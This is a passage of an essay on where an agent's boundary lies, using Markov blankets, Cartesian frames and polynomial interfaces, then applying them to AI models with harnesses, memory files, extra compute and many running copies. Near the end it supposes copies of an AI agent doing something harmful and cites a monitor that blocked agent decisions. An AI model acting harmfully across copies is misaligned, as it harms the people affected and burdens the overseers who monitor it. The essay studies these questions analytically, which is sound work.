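Suppose someone feels the pavement with a cane. The pavement is equally likely to be rough or smooth. The vibration at the tip matches the pavement nine times in ten, the vibration at the palm matches the tip nine times in ten, and the user's belief matches the palm nine times in ten. The belief is correct 76% of the time, so it carries 0.20 bits about the pavement.

For the edge to lie at the palm, the belief must be independent of everything beyond the palm once you know the palm's state:

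I(belief; tip, pavement | palm) = 0

For the edge to lie at the tip, the palm and the belief must be independent of the pavement once you know the tip's state:

I(belief, palm; pavement | tip) = 0

Both conditions hold exactly, because each variable in the chain depends only on the one before it. Cutting the chain halfway along the cane, or at the receptors in the skin, where Hohwy puts the boundary, also gives zero.

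Adding action doesn't break the tie. Let the user choose how hard to tap, and let that choice reach the pavement only through the hand and then the tip:

| Edge | Inside | Blanket | Outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palm | choice, belief | hand's push, palm's vibration | tip, pavement |
| Tip | choice, belief, hand, palm | tip's push, tip's vibration | pavement |

In both rows, the inside and the outside are independent once you know the blanket. The rows differ only in whether the hand and palm count as boundary or inside, and whether the tip counts as outside or boundary.

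A real cane user might also hear the tip. If the sound matches the tip's vibration nine times in ten, about 0.21 bits bypass the palm, so the palm edge fails while the tip edge still holds. Adding the ears to the palm blanket makes both edges hold again. If the user feels the pavement through their shoes, both edges fail until you add the soles of the feet to each.

Independence doesn't even show whether the cane is in use. If the user leans it against a wall and has no other way to sense the pavement, the tip condition still gives zero, because there is nothing left to screen off. Detecting the change requires measuring how much the belief depends on the tip, which is 0.32 bits while the user holds the cane and zero afterwards. This dependence is a sensible measure of use, but it doesn't make the cane part of the person, since a doorbell also carries information to whoever hears it.

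The rod experiments are consistent with both boundaries. They show that a good deal of information travels from the tool to the brain through vibrations in the hand. Hohwy can point to the hand as the bottleneck, while Clark can cite how well the user senses things beyond it.

Evidence about the body schema wouldn't decide between them either. If tools lengthen the arm that the brain represents, Hohwy can say that the brain's model has changed but is still behind the same receptors. If they don't, Clark's view is little affected, since nobody thinks a notebook has to feel like a longer arm to count as part of the mind. The experiments are more useful to someone who already accepts Clark's view that a tool must be well integrated to count, because they offer ways to measure integration.

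Even then, the agent's boundary can't simply be the boundary of the body its brain represents. Cardinali's participants kept moving differently for at least 10 to 15 minutes after they put the grabber down. If their brains did represent a longer arm, that arm extended into empty space during those minutes.

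## An agent that picks up a key

A Cartesian frame lists what an agent can do and what would result, not the agent's parts, so it makes no difference whether a tool becomes part of its user's body. By this standard, someone who picks up the key to a locked door has gained something if the door is controllable now and wasn't before.

Garrabrant's account of how an agent persists through time includes a theorem that the agent never gains control of anything. Picking up a key looks like an easy counterexample.

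### Time in a Cartesian frame

If the worlds in a frame are complete histories, each of the agent's options is a policy for its whole life. To add time, Garrabrant groups the histories at each moment, putting two in the same group if they are identical up to then. The groups get smaller as time passes, because histories that began the same way start to differ.

He then makes a new frame for each moment, in which the agent's earlier choices count as part of the environment. The original agent's behaviour is the joint product of its earlier and later choices, and the new frame's agent makes only the later ones. This makes it a subagent of the original, much as a player is a subagent of a team. Each subagent covers everything the agent does from its moment onwards, and a persisting agent is the whole series of these subagents.

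In Garrabrant's example, Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number. Yosef chooses the first digit, then Zoe chooses the second, then Yosef chooses the third. At the start Yosef has eight options, because he can pick either first digit and has four policies for the third (0, 1, the same as Zoe's digit, or the opposite). He controls the first and third digits but doesn't observe Zoe's, because he can use it to choose his third digit but not his first.

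After Yosef's first choice, the environment has four columns, one for each combination of the first two digits. Yosef has 16 options, because his third digit can depend on both of the others. He has twice as many rows as before but less control, because he can no longer choose the first digit. However, he now observes Zoe's digit.

The same thing happens in every frame. If the later agent can ensure some property, it has an option that brings the property about whatever the environment does, and the environment now includes the agent's own earlier choices. The earlier agent could therefore already ensure the property by making any of those choices and then following the same option. The same argument applies to preventing a property, so the earlier agent could control anything the later agent can.

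For observables, the argument runs the other way and shows that if the earlier agent observes a property, the later agent does too. Given an early choice, any two options of the later agent each specify a way to continue it. Because the earlier agent observes the property, it has a policy that copies one continuation when the property holds and the other when it doesn't. In any given environment, both continuations have the same early history, so this policy has it too. The policy therefore continues the same early choice, and the later agent can use it. Repeating this for every early choice gives the later agent the conditional policy it needs.

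Garrabrant proves both results for any two moments. He pictures time as an exchange in which the agent gives up control of the world and becomes able to make its choices depend on it. (He was less sure that this was the best way to represent time, and thought he had only made a start.)

### A key on a hook

Suppose that a key always hangs beside a locked door, and that someone walking past has one chance to take it.

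| | Key on the hook |
| --- | --- |
| Leave the key | key on hook, door shut |
| Take the key but don't use it | key in hand, door shut |
| Take the key and open the door | key in hand, door open |

The agent controls the door from the start, because it opens in one row and stays shut in the others. Taking the key therefore can't add the door to what she controls.

In Garrabrant's account, she actually loses control of the door once her chance to take the key has passed. Her decision about the key has joined the environment, so the frame looks like this:

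| | She left the key | She took the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't open the door | key on hook, door shut | key in hand, door shut |
| Open the door if she has the key | key on hook, door shut | key in hand, door open |

The door stays shut in the left column whatever she does now, so she can't ensure it opens. If we delete that column, she controls the door again. Taking the key preserved an ability she would otherwise have lost.

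Now suppose that the key may or may not be there.

| | Key on the hook | No key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave any key | key on hook, door shut | no key, door shut |
| Take any key but don't use it | key in hand, door shut | no key, door shut |
| Take any key and open the door | key in hand, door open | no key, door shut |

She can still prevent the door from opening, but she can't ensure that it opens, so she doesn't control it. She doesn't control anything else in this frame either, because the right column holds the same world in every row, as the meteor column did for the umbrella carrier. If we assume that someone supplies a key, we can drop the right column. The frame then becomes the one-column matrix above, and she controls the door.

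According to the frame, she still doesn't control the door when she sees the key. When she looks at the hook, the histories up to then fall into two groups, one with a key and one without. None of her choices has affected which group she is in, so there is nothing to move into the environment, and the matrix stays the same.

This is because Garrabrant's series of frames keeps every history and only distinguishes more of them as time passes. He considers this better motivated than a view of time in which the agent eliminates the histories she now knows didn't happen. On that alternative view, she deletes the no-key column when she sees the key, and the door becomes controllable. The theorem doesn't conflict with the ordinary idea of gaining a tool, because the gain comes from deleting a column and the theorem covers only the case where every column is kept.

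The view that Garrabrant likes less seems more useful for describing tools. Someone who asks what a person can do with a key usually assumes that the person has one.

### Assuming, committing, externalizing and internalizing

Deleting a column is one of four operations that turn one frame into another:

| Operation | What it does | With the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume | deletes columns | there is a key on the hook |
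| Commit | deletes rows | she promises not to open the door |
| Externalize | moves part of the agent's choice into the environment | her decision about the key is in the past |
| Internalize | moves part of the environment's choice into the agent | whoever hangs up the key joins her |

If you turn a matrix on its side, so that its rows become columns, committing becomes assuming and externalizing becomes internalizing.

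Assuming can only add to what an agent controls, because a policy that works in every column still works when some columns are removed. Committing can only reduce what she controls, and whether it does depends on the commitment. She loses control of the door if she commits to leaving it alone, but she keeps control of the door if she commits only to taking the key.

The order of the operations can matter. In the one-column matrix, we can't assume that she has the key, because that depends on what she does, just as the cell's survival depended on whether it repaired its membrane. Once we externalize her decision, "she took the key" is a column of its own, and we can assume it. Similarly, if we first move the cell's past repairs into the environment, we can assume that they happened and leave its future choices open.

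Internalizing the supply of keys in the two-column matrix does more than add a tool to the agent. It produces an agent that decides both whether there is a key and what to do with it, and so controls the door. This makes sense if the new agent is a pair of people, one of whom hangs up the key, but it makes less sense when the key itself is what joins the agent. If the lock sometimes sticks, an agent that had internalized the sticking would choose when it happened. Users don't choose how their tools fail, so a frame that includes the tool in the agent needs another way to leave the failures outside.

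Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild treat someone who has made a commitment as a subagent of her earlier self, because she has fewer options in the same environment. Getting a key adds options, so by the same reasoning, someone without a key is a subagent of the person she becomes when she gets one. This reverses the order in the account of time, where the later agent is always a subagent of the earlier one.

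### One frame or two

There are therefore two ways to represent someone who gets a key. The first uses a single frame for her whole history, which includes the key from the beginning. The rows of the first matrix already contain every ability she will ever have, even those she can use only in certain columns. If nothing could stop a newborn baby from growing up and learning to drive, the baby would already control which way a car turns thirty years later. This is a reasonable way to describe plans and policies, but no event in it corresponds to gaining a tool.

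Alternatively, you can use one frame for before and one for after. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild do this for the driver who discovers a third road. The entries in their matrices measure how much she likes each drive. The seaside road is worth 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, the highway is always worth 5, and the new country road is always worth 6. The discovery lets her guarantee a drive worth at least 6, which she couldn't do before. She could already prevent one by taking the highway, so she has gained control over whether the drive is worth at least 6.

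A morphism connects her old frame to her new one, but it doesn't show that both frames describe the same driver. Suppose her neighbour has always known about the country road and likes the three drives exactly as much as she does. His frame is then the same as her new one, so the same morphism connects her old frame to his. Morphisms compare what two agents can do, and the result is the same whether the agents are one person at two times or two people on the same street. Deciding which frames belong to the same agent requires an additional rule, which would have to refer to something outside the frames, such as a continuous body or memory.

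### Interfaces that depend on the current state

Polynomial functors, from category theory, can model a single system whose channels change. Spivak (2020), in *Poly*, uses them for machines that take inputs, change their state and produce outputs, where the available inputs can depend on the machine's current state. *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (2026) uses the same kind of model for systems that change in discrete steps.

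Take a hand that can move left or right, and can feel whether something touches its knuckles. Its interface is 2y². The coefficient counts the hand's positions, which are its two movements, and the exponent counts the readings it could get in each. When the hand holds a cane, it can still move left or right, but it can also feel whether something touches the tip. It now has four possible readings (neither, knuckles only, tip only, or both), so the interface is 2y⁴. The full interface is

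2y² + 2y⁴

where the plus sign means "or". At any moment the hand is in one of four positions, and the position determines how many readings are possible. Niu and Spivak (2023), in *Polynomial Functors*, call the readings "directions", because each one can send the system somewhere different. (The word "functor" reflects the fact that y can stand for any set, where in school algebra it stands for a number.)

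The second term also follows from the parts. A cane with one position and a tip that is either touched or not has the interface y². The operation ⊗ puts two systems side by side by multiplying their numbers of positions and their numbers of readings, so 2y² ⊗ y² = 2y⁴. The whole expression therefore describes a hand either alone or with a cane.

The interface doesn't yet include any behaviour. For that, Spivak uses a map

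Sy^S → p

where S is the set of the system's states and p is its interface. The map does two things. It gives each state a position, and for each reading possible in that position, it gives the next state. With one state for each position, the hand's map needs 12 entries, two for each movement with the hand empty and four for each movement with the cane. In one such map, the empty hand sweeps from side to side until its knuckles touch something, and then it takes hold and goes on sweeping with the cane.

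A fixed interface would need the same readings in every position, so it would be 4y⁴. The map would need 16 entries, including four for how the empty hand responds to a touch at the tip of a cane it isn't holding.

*Polynomial Life* (Smithe, 2022) uses polynomials in this way to describe living bodies. A hedgehog that rolls into a ball changes which signals can reach it, because its belly is no longer exposed. Someone who picks up a piece of chalk also changes shape, by coupling to another system. Smithe suggests that the algebra could make talk of Markov blankets more precise where that talk has departed from the statistical definition.

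The map links before and after, which the pair of Cartesian frames did not. The empty hand and the hand with the cane share one set of states, and a particular reading takes the system from one to the other. You can follow the hand as it picks up the cane, puts it down and picks it up again.

### What the polynomial leaves out

Whoever writes the interface still has to include the cane before the hand has found it. If the hand later picks up an umbrella with a button on the handle, the polynomial 2y² + 2y⁴ has no term for the umbrella. The frame over whole histories has the same limitation, since the key was in it from the start.

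The shared set of states doesn't explain why the two terms belong to one agent, either. The polynomial has the same form for two runners in a relay as for a hand with and without its cane. One runner's positions could make up the first term and the next runner's the second, with the handover of the baton as the step between them.

A third gap is that nothing in the hand's polynomial requires there to be a cane. A system produces its own position, so the hand enters a cane position whenever its map sends it there. Under the map above, this happens whenever its knuckles touch something, even a hedge. In the two-column matrix, by contrast, the result depended on whether there was a key on the hook.

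Spivak handles this by treating the tool as a separate system and letting the connections change. In one of his examples, a person assembling a machine can leave two units apart or join them, and joining them makes the output of one the input of the other. If the cane were modeled this way, its tip would vibrate whether or not anyone was holding it, and the hand's position would determine whether the vibration reached the hand. The hand could then feel something through a cane only if there was a cane. But Spivak notes that the receiving unit needs a default input for when nothing is attached. The empty hand would need one too, so its interface would be fixed again, with a permanent channel that usually carries nothing.

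These two descriptions also place the agent's boundary differently. In 2y² + 2y⁴, the cane's tip is part of the agent's interface, while in the version with changing connections, the cane remains an outside object that the agent connects to. Clark would presumably choose the first description and Hohwy the second, and the algebra works equally well for both.

### Getting on a bicycle

In *Structured Active Inference*, Smithe (2024) asks how to model an agent as it gets on a bicycle. Active inference, the part of the free energy principle that deals with action, describes agents as choosing what to do by predicting what they will sense. Smithe observes that existing versions have no standard answer to this question, because they mostly suit agents whose Markov blankets never change. Smithe proposes polynomial interfaces as a generalization of the blanket.

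In this version the polynomial belongs to the agent's model of the world, so the parts swap roles. The positions are what the agent might observe, and the exponents count the actions open to it in each case. For the locked door, the polynomial could be y + y². The y term covers seeing no key, when the agent can only wait, and the y² term covers seeing one, when it can wait or open the door. A plan that uses the key before there is one is invalid. In ordinary active inference, every action is available in every state, so nothing excludes such a plan.

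But an agent also needs something that chooses the actions, which Smithe calls a controller. The controller chooses one available action for each possible observation, and then receives an observation. For the door, it has two policies, "always wait" and "open the door if there is a key", and there are two possible observations, so its interface is 2y². A controller's interface is a single term like this for any polynomial, so it never changes. With "key" and "no key" as columns, the two policies give the two-column matrix again, without the row in which she takes the key and doesn't use it. The model's interface depends on its state, but the controller chooses from a complete list of policies, as the agent of a Cartesian frame does.

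Smithe's answer to the bicycle question goes further. It treats an agent's possible structures as places and the changes between them as paths, so the agent can choose a new structure the way it would choose where to go. The idea is only outlined in an extended abstract announcing work in progress, so it is hard to judge. It seems that someone would still have to specify the possible structures before the agent could choose among them. Smithe's earlier paper also leaves open how to express an organism's upkeep of its own form. The goal would be something like "maintain my morphology", which refers to itself, and Smithe had several ideas for encoding it but had not settled on one.

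Researchers don't yet have a common vocabulary for comparing these proposals. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* describes a 2024 workshop on the mathematics of boundaries, where a small group reviewed one of the talks and found that each member had been translating its symbols into a different formalism, in one case polynomial functors. The group drafted shared definitions of "interface", "system" and "interaction", but had not yet defined "part of the system".

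## An AI system given tools, memory and more compute

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the same set of puzzle games with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around an AI model that supplies its tools, memory and context and carries out its actions. Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that the model uses to turn one text into another. If the agent is just these weights, it was the same agent with both harnesses.

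### One model with two harnesses

The games belong to a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. At each turn, the player gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a choice of legal moves, and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained the scoring when the benchmark came out. The score for a level is the human's number of moves divided by the AI's, squared and capped at 100%. A model that needs ten times as many moves as the human therefore gets 1%. Only moves that change the game count, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score.

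ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model must decide what to write in its notes, which it carries forward. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by summarizing them (compaction).

The two best scores also came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

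| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At equal reasoning effort, the gap between the Provider Adapter and the Standard harness ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra did better with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

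ARC Prize switched on both memory features together, so the scores don't separate their effects. But with effort set to "none", the gap is still more than 60 points, and there is presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain at that setting probably came from how the harness handled the conversation.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is room for at most 42 of the 4,096-cell grids at one character per cell. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,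 and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in making its model look good, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed an even larger gap.

Newer models still score higher with a provider adapter than with the Standard harness. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that, in ARC Prize's December results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. The best Standard score was 81.2%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

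### What the scores are scores of

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter tests how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize believes a future AI with human-level generality should be able to manage with the minimal interface.

ARC Prize also tried a harness in which Astra could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra started with a program for navigation, then added programs for combat, for guards on patrol, and for checking its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no such tools.

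That description fits all three harnesses. In each, the player receives grids and returns moves, and the benchmark counts the moves as they enter the game. Everything on the player's side of that boundary counts as part of the player, including the weights, notes, summaries and code. A search program can therefore try a thousand routes through a maze without adding to the move count.

Where you draw the boundary changes the number of agents but not the scores. If it includes the harness, there are two agents playing the same games, but if it includes only the weights, there is one agent in two environments, one of which has a better memory.

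The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers a harness unfair if someone built it to solve the benchmark or if it contains knowledge of the benchmark's format. He accepts general-purpose settings that are available to every user. This rule is about who deserves credit for solving a game, and it doesn't depend on whether the harness is part of the agent.

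There is good evidence that the distinction matters. The Decoder reported that in one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Some harnesses are harder to classify, though. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They reported 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games without any change to its weights. They built the harness for this kind of game, but writing down your theory and testing it is useful almost everywhere. (ARC Prize hasn't verified the result. When a game went badly, Zeng and colleagues also ran it again with more reasoning and kept the better score.)

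### A file between two sessions

To see what memory does to a boundary, we can reduce it to one bit.

Suppose that a model runs in two separate sessions with unrelated prompts. Both sessions use the same weights, so someone who didn't know the weights could learn something about one session by watching the other. (This becomes more important when many instances of a model run at once.) For someone who does know the weights, the sessions are independent:

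I(session 1; session 2 | weights) = 0

Now add a file. Session one picks a random bit, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and writes it to the file. Session two reads it. Then

I(session 1; session 2 | weights) = 1 bit

I(session 1; session 2 | weights, file) = 0

The weights and the file together are therefore a Markov blanket between the sessions. But we still don't know whether the file is part of the agent, because that depends on what we take the agent to be:

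| The agent | The file | What separates inside from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Session two | boundary | the weights and the file |
| Both sessions and the file | inside | prompts and replies |
| Both sessions without the file | outside | prompts, replies, and what the sessions write to and read from the file |

All three divisions satisfy the blanket condition, much as the edge of a cane user could lie at the palm or at the tip.

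We can break the tie by letting someone else write to the file. If a user flips the bit between sessions one time in ten, the sessions share only 0.53 bits. Critch's infiltration measures how much the environment affects the inside without going through the boundary. Infiltration at that step is 0.47 bits if the file counts as inside, because the user's edits bypass the boundary. If the file counts as outside, infiltration is zero, because the model affects the file by writing to it and learns about it by reading it.

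So a private file can go on either side of the agent's boundary, but a file that other people edit belongs outside unless you accept a leaky boundary. This seems about right for Clark's notebooks too, since a diary that only you write in is more plausibly part of your mind than a whiteboard in a shared office is.

Infiltration is also zero if a user could edit the file but never does. So a good test of whether the file is private has to include attempts to disturb it, just as it would for a cell's boundary.

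A harness's memory between moves works like the file between sessions, except that some of it may be hidden from the tester. The notes in the Standard harness are visible, so a tester could in principle check whether they account for all the influence of earlier reasoning on later moves. The Provider Adapter carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. A tester who conditioned only on the visible conversation could find that Astra's earlier and later reasoning still shared information. The blanket would include the hidden reasoning, but the tester couldn't measure it.

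### Connecting a new tool

Blankets and polynomial interfaces both need a list of the agent's channels in advance, so a model of a hand couldn't include an umbrella the hand hadn't yet picked up. This is less of a problem for a language model, because it can use almost any tool by reading and writing text.

*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) sets out the usual arrangement in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. The interface is a pair (A, O), where A is a finite set of actions and O is a finite set of observations. The environment is a function

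e: H × A → Δ(O)

which takes the history so far and the agent's latest action, and gives a probability for each possible observation. Any agent can be paired with any environment that has the same interface.

For a language model, A and O can both be the set of tokens, the pieces of words that it reads and writes. Connecting a code interpreter then adds nothing to A or O. The change is in e, because a request to run a program used to get no result and now gets the program's output. Since e takes the whole history into account, a single e can describe an environment that returns nothing for such requests for a hundred turns and then starts returning output.

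A blanket model of the same event needs three variables from the start: whether the interpreter is connected, what the model sends to it, and what comes back. It doesn't need a separate variable for Astra's maze program or any other tool sent to the interpreter, because each is one of the texts that the model could send.

The drawback is that you can no longer learn much about what the agent can do from the list of variables. A maze solver and a shopping list are both just texts, so the list doesn't show when Astra got better at mazes.

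The set of actions does grow if we put the boundary further out. Suppose the agent is the model plus its harness, and an action is something that happens on a computer, such as saving or deleting a file. If the harness can't delete files, an update could add that action. But if we put the boundary at the edge of an ARC game, the interpreter doesn't change the interface, because the agent can still only make the game's legal moves.

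Reinforcement-learning researchers were studying agents with changing sets of actions before harnesses like these existed. In one approach, the agent chooses an effect and then looks up the available action that comes closest to producing it. A new action then needs only a new entry in the lookup, and the agent can keep what it has learned about which effects are useful. Someone still has to choose the space of possible effects, and the approach works well if that space is broad enough from the start.

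### More time to think

Extra compute is different because it doesn't have to open a new channel. Suppose a prompt contains a large number, and the model has to say whether it is prime. The number determines the answer, so conditioning on it leaves no uncertainty. A blanket at the prompt is the same whether the model has time for two steps of reasoning or two million. A more detailed description of the system could include all two million steps as variables and leave most of them blank when the budget is small. Even then, the extra steps are all inside the boundary, so it doesn't move.

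In a Cartesian frame, a model with a small compute budget has two rows, because it can say "prime" or "not prime" but can't make its answer depend on which is true. A larger budget adds the policies "say prime only if it is" and "say prime only if it isn't", which are the same kind of conditional rows that let the umbrella carrier see the weather. By Garrabrant's definition, the extra compute has made it observable whether the number is prime, even though the number was in the prompt under both budgets.

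The improvement shows up in the matrix, which is a strength of frames if you care about what an agent can do. But you can't tell from the frame whether a model has had more time to think or has received a list of primes.

The ARC results suggest that the benefit of extra reasoning depends on memory. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 35.2% with no reasoning to 62.7% with the maximum, although it scored lower with low reasoning effort than with none. With the Provider Adapter, all six scores were within about three points of each other. This may be because a model with a poor memory spends much of its reasoning on things it has already worked out.

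More reasoning effort doesn't necessarily increase total compute. Maximum effort was the cheapest setting with both harnesses. With the Standard harness, it cost $26,098, compared with $49,791 for no reasoning, probably because a player that reasons more carefully needs fewer turns.

### Which quantities depend on the boundary

Whether the harness counts as part of the agent can affect what theorists can prove about the agent. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) studies this problem for Q*, a function that gives the highest average reward an agent could get after taking a given action in a given situation.

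In a simple example, a game shows one of two screens, each half the time. Moving left wins a point on one screen, and moving right wins a point on the other. The player's software first passes each screen through a fixed filter that makes the two look identical. We can count the filter as part of the environment or part of the agent without changing what the software does. If it is part of the environment, the agent sees the same picture every time, and Q* is 0.5 for both moves. If it is part of the agent, the agent receives two different screens, and Q* is 1 for the winning move on each.

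Proofs about learning algorithms often assume that the learner can represent Q*. This is easy if the filter is part of the environment, because the learner only needs to store 0.5 for each move, but impossible if the filter is part of the agent, because everything after the filter treats the two screens alike. So whether a proof applies to a program can depend on where someone drew the boundary. Jiang finds that many algorithms behave the same wherever the boundary is, but that many analyses of them depend on its location. For one standard algorithm, Fitted Q-Iteration, he gives an analysis whose assumptions and guarantees are the same wherever the boundary is.

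A harness that discards old messages is a filter of this kind. If the harness is part of the agent, Sol's 13.3% should be compared with the best possible play by someone who has seen the whole game. If it's part of the environment, the fair comparison is with the best possible play by someone with the same memory gaps. OpenAI blamed the harness, so it was in effect using the second comparison.

### Agency relative to a frame

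In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a "reference frame" (unrelated to Cartesian frames), meaning a set of choices made by the observer. They start from a definition that gives an agent four features: a boundary, actions that originate in the agent, goals, and behaviour that adapts in pursuit of those goals. They argue that each feature depends on a choice.

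The physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates how an agent's boundary can shift, because the stick can count as part of the person for some activities.

To illustrate where actions originate, they contrast a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball with a bird flapping its wings. Only the bird seems to be the source of its own movement. But the results of causal methods for telling the two cases apart depend on which variables you put in the model, as Bruineberg and colleagues found for Markov blankets.

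It is hard to infer a system's goal from its behaviour because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could have the goal of doing that. More generally, any behaviour is optimal for an agent that gets zero reward whatever it does. An observer therefore needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to decide which goals are meaningful.

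Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule for responding to inputs adapts if giving different outputs for different inputs is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

The file example supports this last argument and also shows that moving the boundary can change whether a system counts as adapting, even if the standard for adaptation stays the same. A model with frozen weights is a fixed rule, so by the stricter standard it doesn't adapt. The weights and the file together do adapt, since the same prompt can get a different reply after session one has written its bit.

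Abel and colleagues repeatedly call these choices arbitrary, but their argument shows only that an observer has to make them. Some choices are better than others. For example, putting a shared file inside the agent creates a leak of 0.47 bits, and putting it outside doesn't. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't given a formal definition or proof, and that it's unclear how to choose an appropriate frame.

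A train's speed depends on the reference frame, but physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and some quantities are the same in all of them. There is no equivalent yet for agent boundaries, though Jiang's results are a small step towards one. Astra's score of 99.9% is the same wherever the boundary is drawn, and the boundary only affects which agent the score is attributed to.

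### Observations that become actions

A reference frame specifies where an agent's boundary is at the time of a measurement, but the agent's abilities can change afterwards. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) includes this kind of change in its definition of an agent. The agent has an accessible history and a repertoire of ways to interact with its environment, and the repertoire can grow when the environment offers something new or when the agent learns new ways to use what it has. A code interpreter fits into the repertoire. The memory file is harder to classify, because it works as part of the accessible history but might also be part of the environment, which includes everything that isn't part of the agent.

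In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta (2024) suggests that the division between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control over its environment and understands it better. For example, a baby at first only sees a lamp go on and off. Once she learns what the switch does, turning on the lamp becomes one of her actions.

In a Cartesian frame, a new switch within the baby's reach adds a row, but learning what an old switch does adds no row, because she could already press it. Gupta's proposal covers both kinds of change, which seems closer to how people talk about learning. But as a result, you can't tell from a shift in the division whether the agent's options or its knowledge changed.

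A change to an AI system's harness can move something across the division in a single step. Suppose a model can read a file of instructions, and an update lets it write to the file too. The model gains control over the file's contents, but the file is no longer reliable evidence of what someone else wanted, just as rain stopped being observable to the umbrella carrier with a rain machine.

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, each note Astra writes is an action on one turn and an observation on the next. When Astra writes that a control is at a certain position on the grid, it chooses the note's content. On the next turn, it observes the note and can no longer choose its content.

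## A program that runs as several copies

When a bacterium divides, its membrane pinches inwards until one closed surface becomes two. A Markov blanket with changing membership doesn't determine whether the daughters are one agent or two, although they look like two. Under Beck and Ramstead's labels, the inside of a thing can be in several pieces, so both daughters could still be labelled as the inside of one object.

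The daughters are also hard to test for independence, because they inherit the same genome. A genome of four million base pairs can store up to eight million bits. An observer who knows the present state of both membranes, but hasn't read the genome, could learn a great deal about one daughter by sequencing the other. Biologists can usually ignore this because they know the species and take its genome as given.

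Programs are easier to copy than cells. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. (Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts it at "over 30,000".) This figure counts running agents. If we instead counted each set of weights as one agent, the total would be the number of models in use, presumably far smaller.

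### One bit in two places

Suppose two computers run the same program, without any randomness and without any connection between them. The program prints 0 or 1, and someone who hasn't seen the code thinks the two are equally likely. Then

I(output 1; output 2) = 1 bit

I(output 1; output 2 | program) = 0

The outputs share a full bit of information even though the computers don't communicate. Someone who knows the program can already predict both outputs, so they learn nothing from seeing one of them.

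This affects what can go wrong when many copies run at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent responds to a certain request by doing something harmful. If 30,000 independent agents get the request, about 300 of them do harm, and the number is almost always between 250 and 350. If the agents are exact copies, then 99 times in 100 none of them does harm, and otherwise all of them do. The average is 300 in both cases. (Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they fall somewhere in between.)

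An overall error rate doesn't distinguish many separate mistakes from a few mistakes that many copies repeated. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. That is more than 20,000 blocked decisions, which could be either.

### Inputs and outputs as a blanket

We might try to draw a blanket around each copy using only its present inputs and outputs. This works for the one-bit program once it has printed its bit, because the bit reveals everything the program contains. Before then it fails, because the two copies share an internal bit that neither has printed.

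A program that contains more fails even after it has printed something. Suppose it receives a red or green signal and has a stored reply to each, and the two replies are independent fair bits. Copy 1 receives red and replies. Then

I(inside 1; inside 2 | copy 1's input and output) = 1 bit

because both copies still contain the reply to green. If the program had replies to a thousand signals, the copies would still share 999 bits.

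In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant tentatively suggests a repair, as an example of how boundaries might relate to time. If an agent's boundary is whatever screens it off from its environment, he writes, we might count the history of the agent's development as part of the boundary. Here, that history is the original file that both copies came from. Given that file, the insides of the two copies share no further information, so the blanket condition holds. But such a boundary is strange, because it includes a file that someone may have deleted years ago, and the two copies' boundaries overlap there.

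The repair also lets every way of dividing the two copies pass the test, because anyone who knows the file knows everything inside both. Half of copy 1's memory combined with half of copy 2's would count as an agent. The grasshopper's model had the same problem once we updated it on everything that happened.

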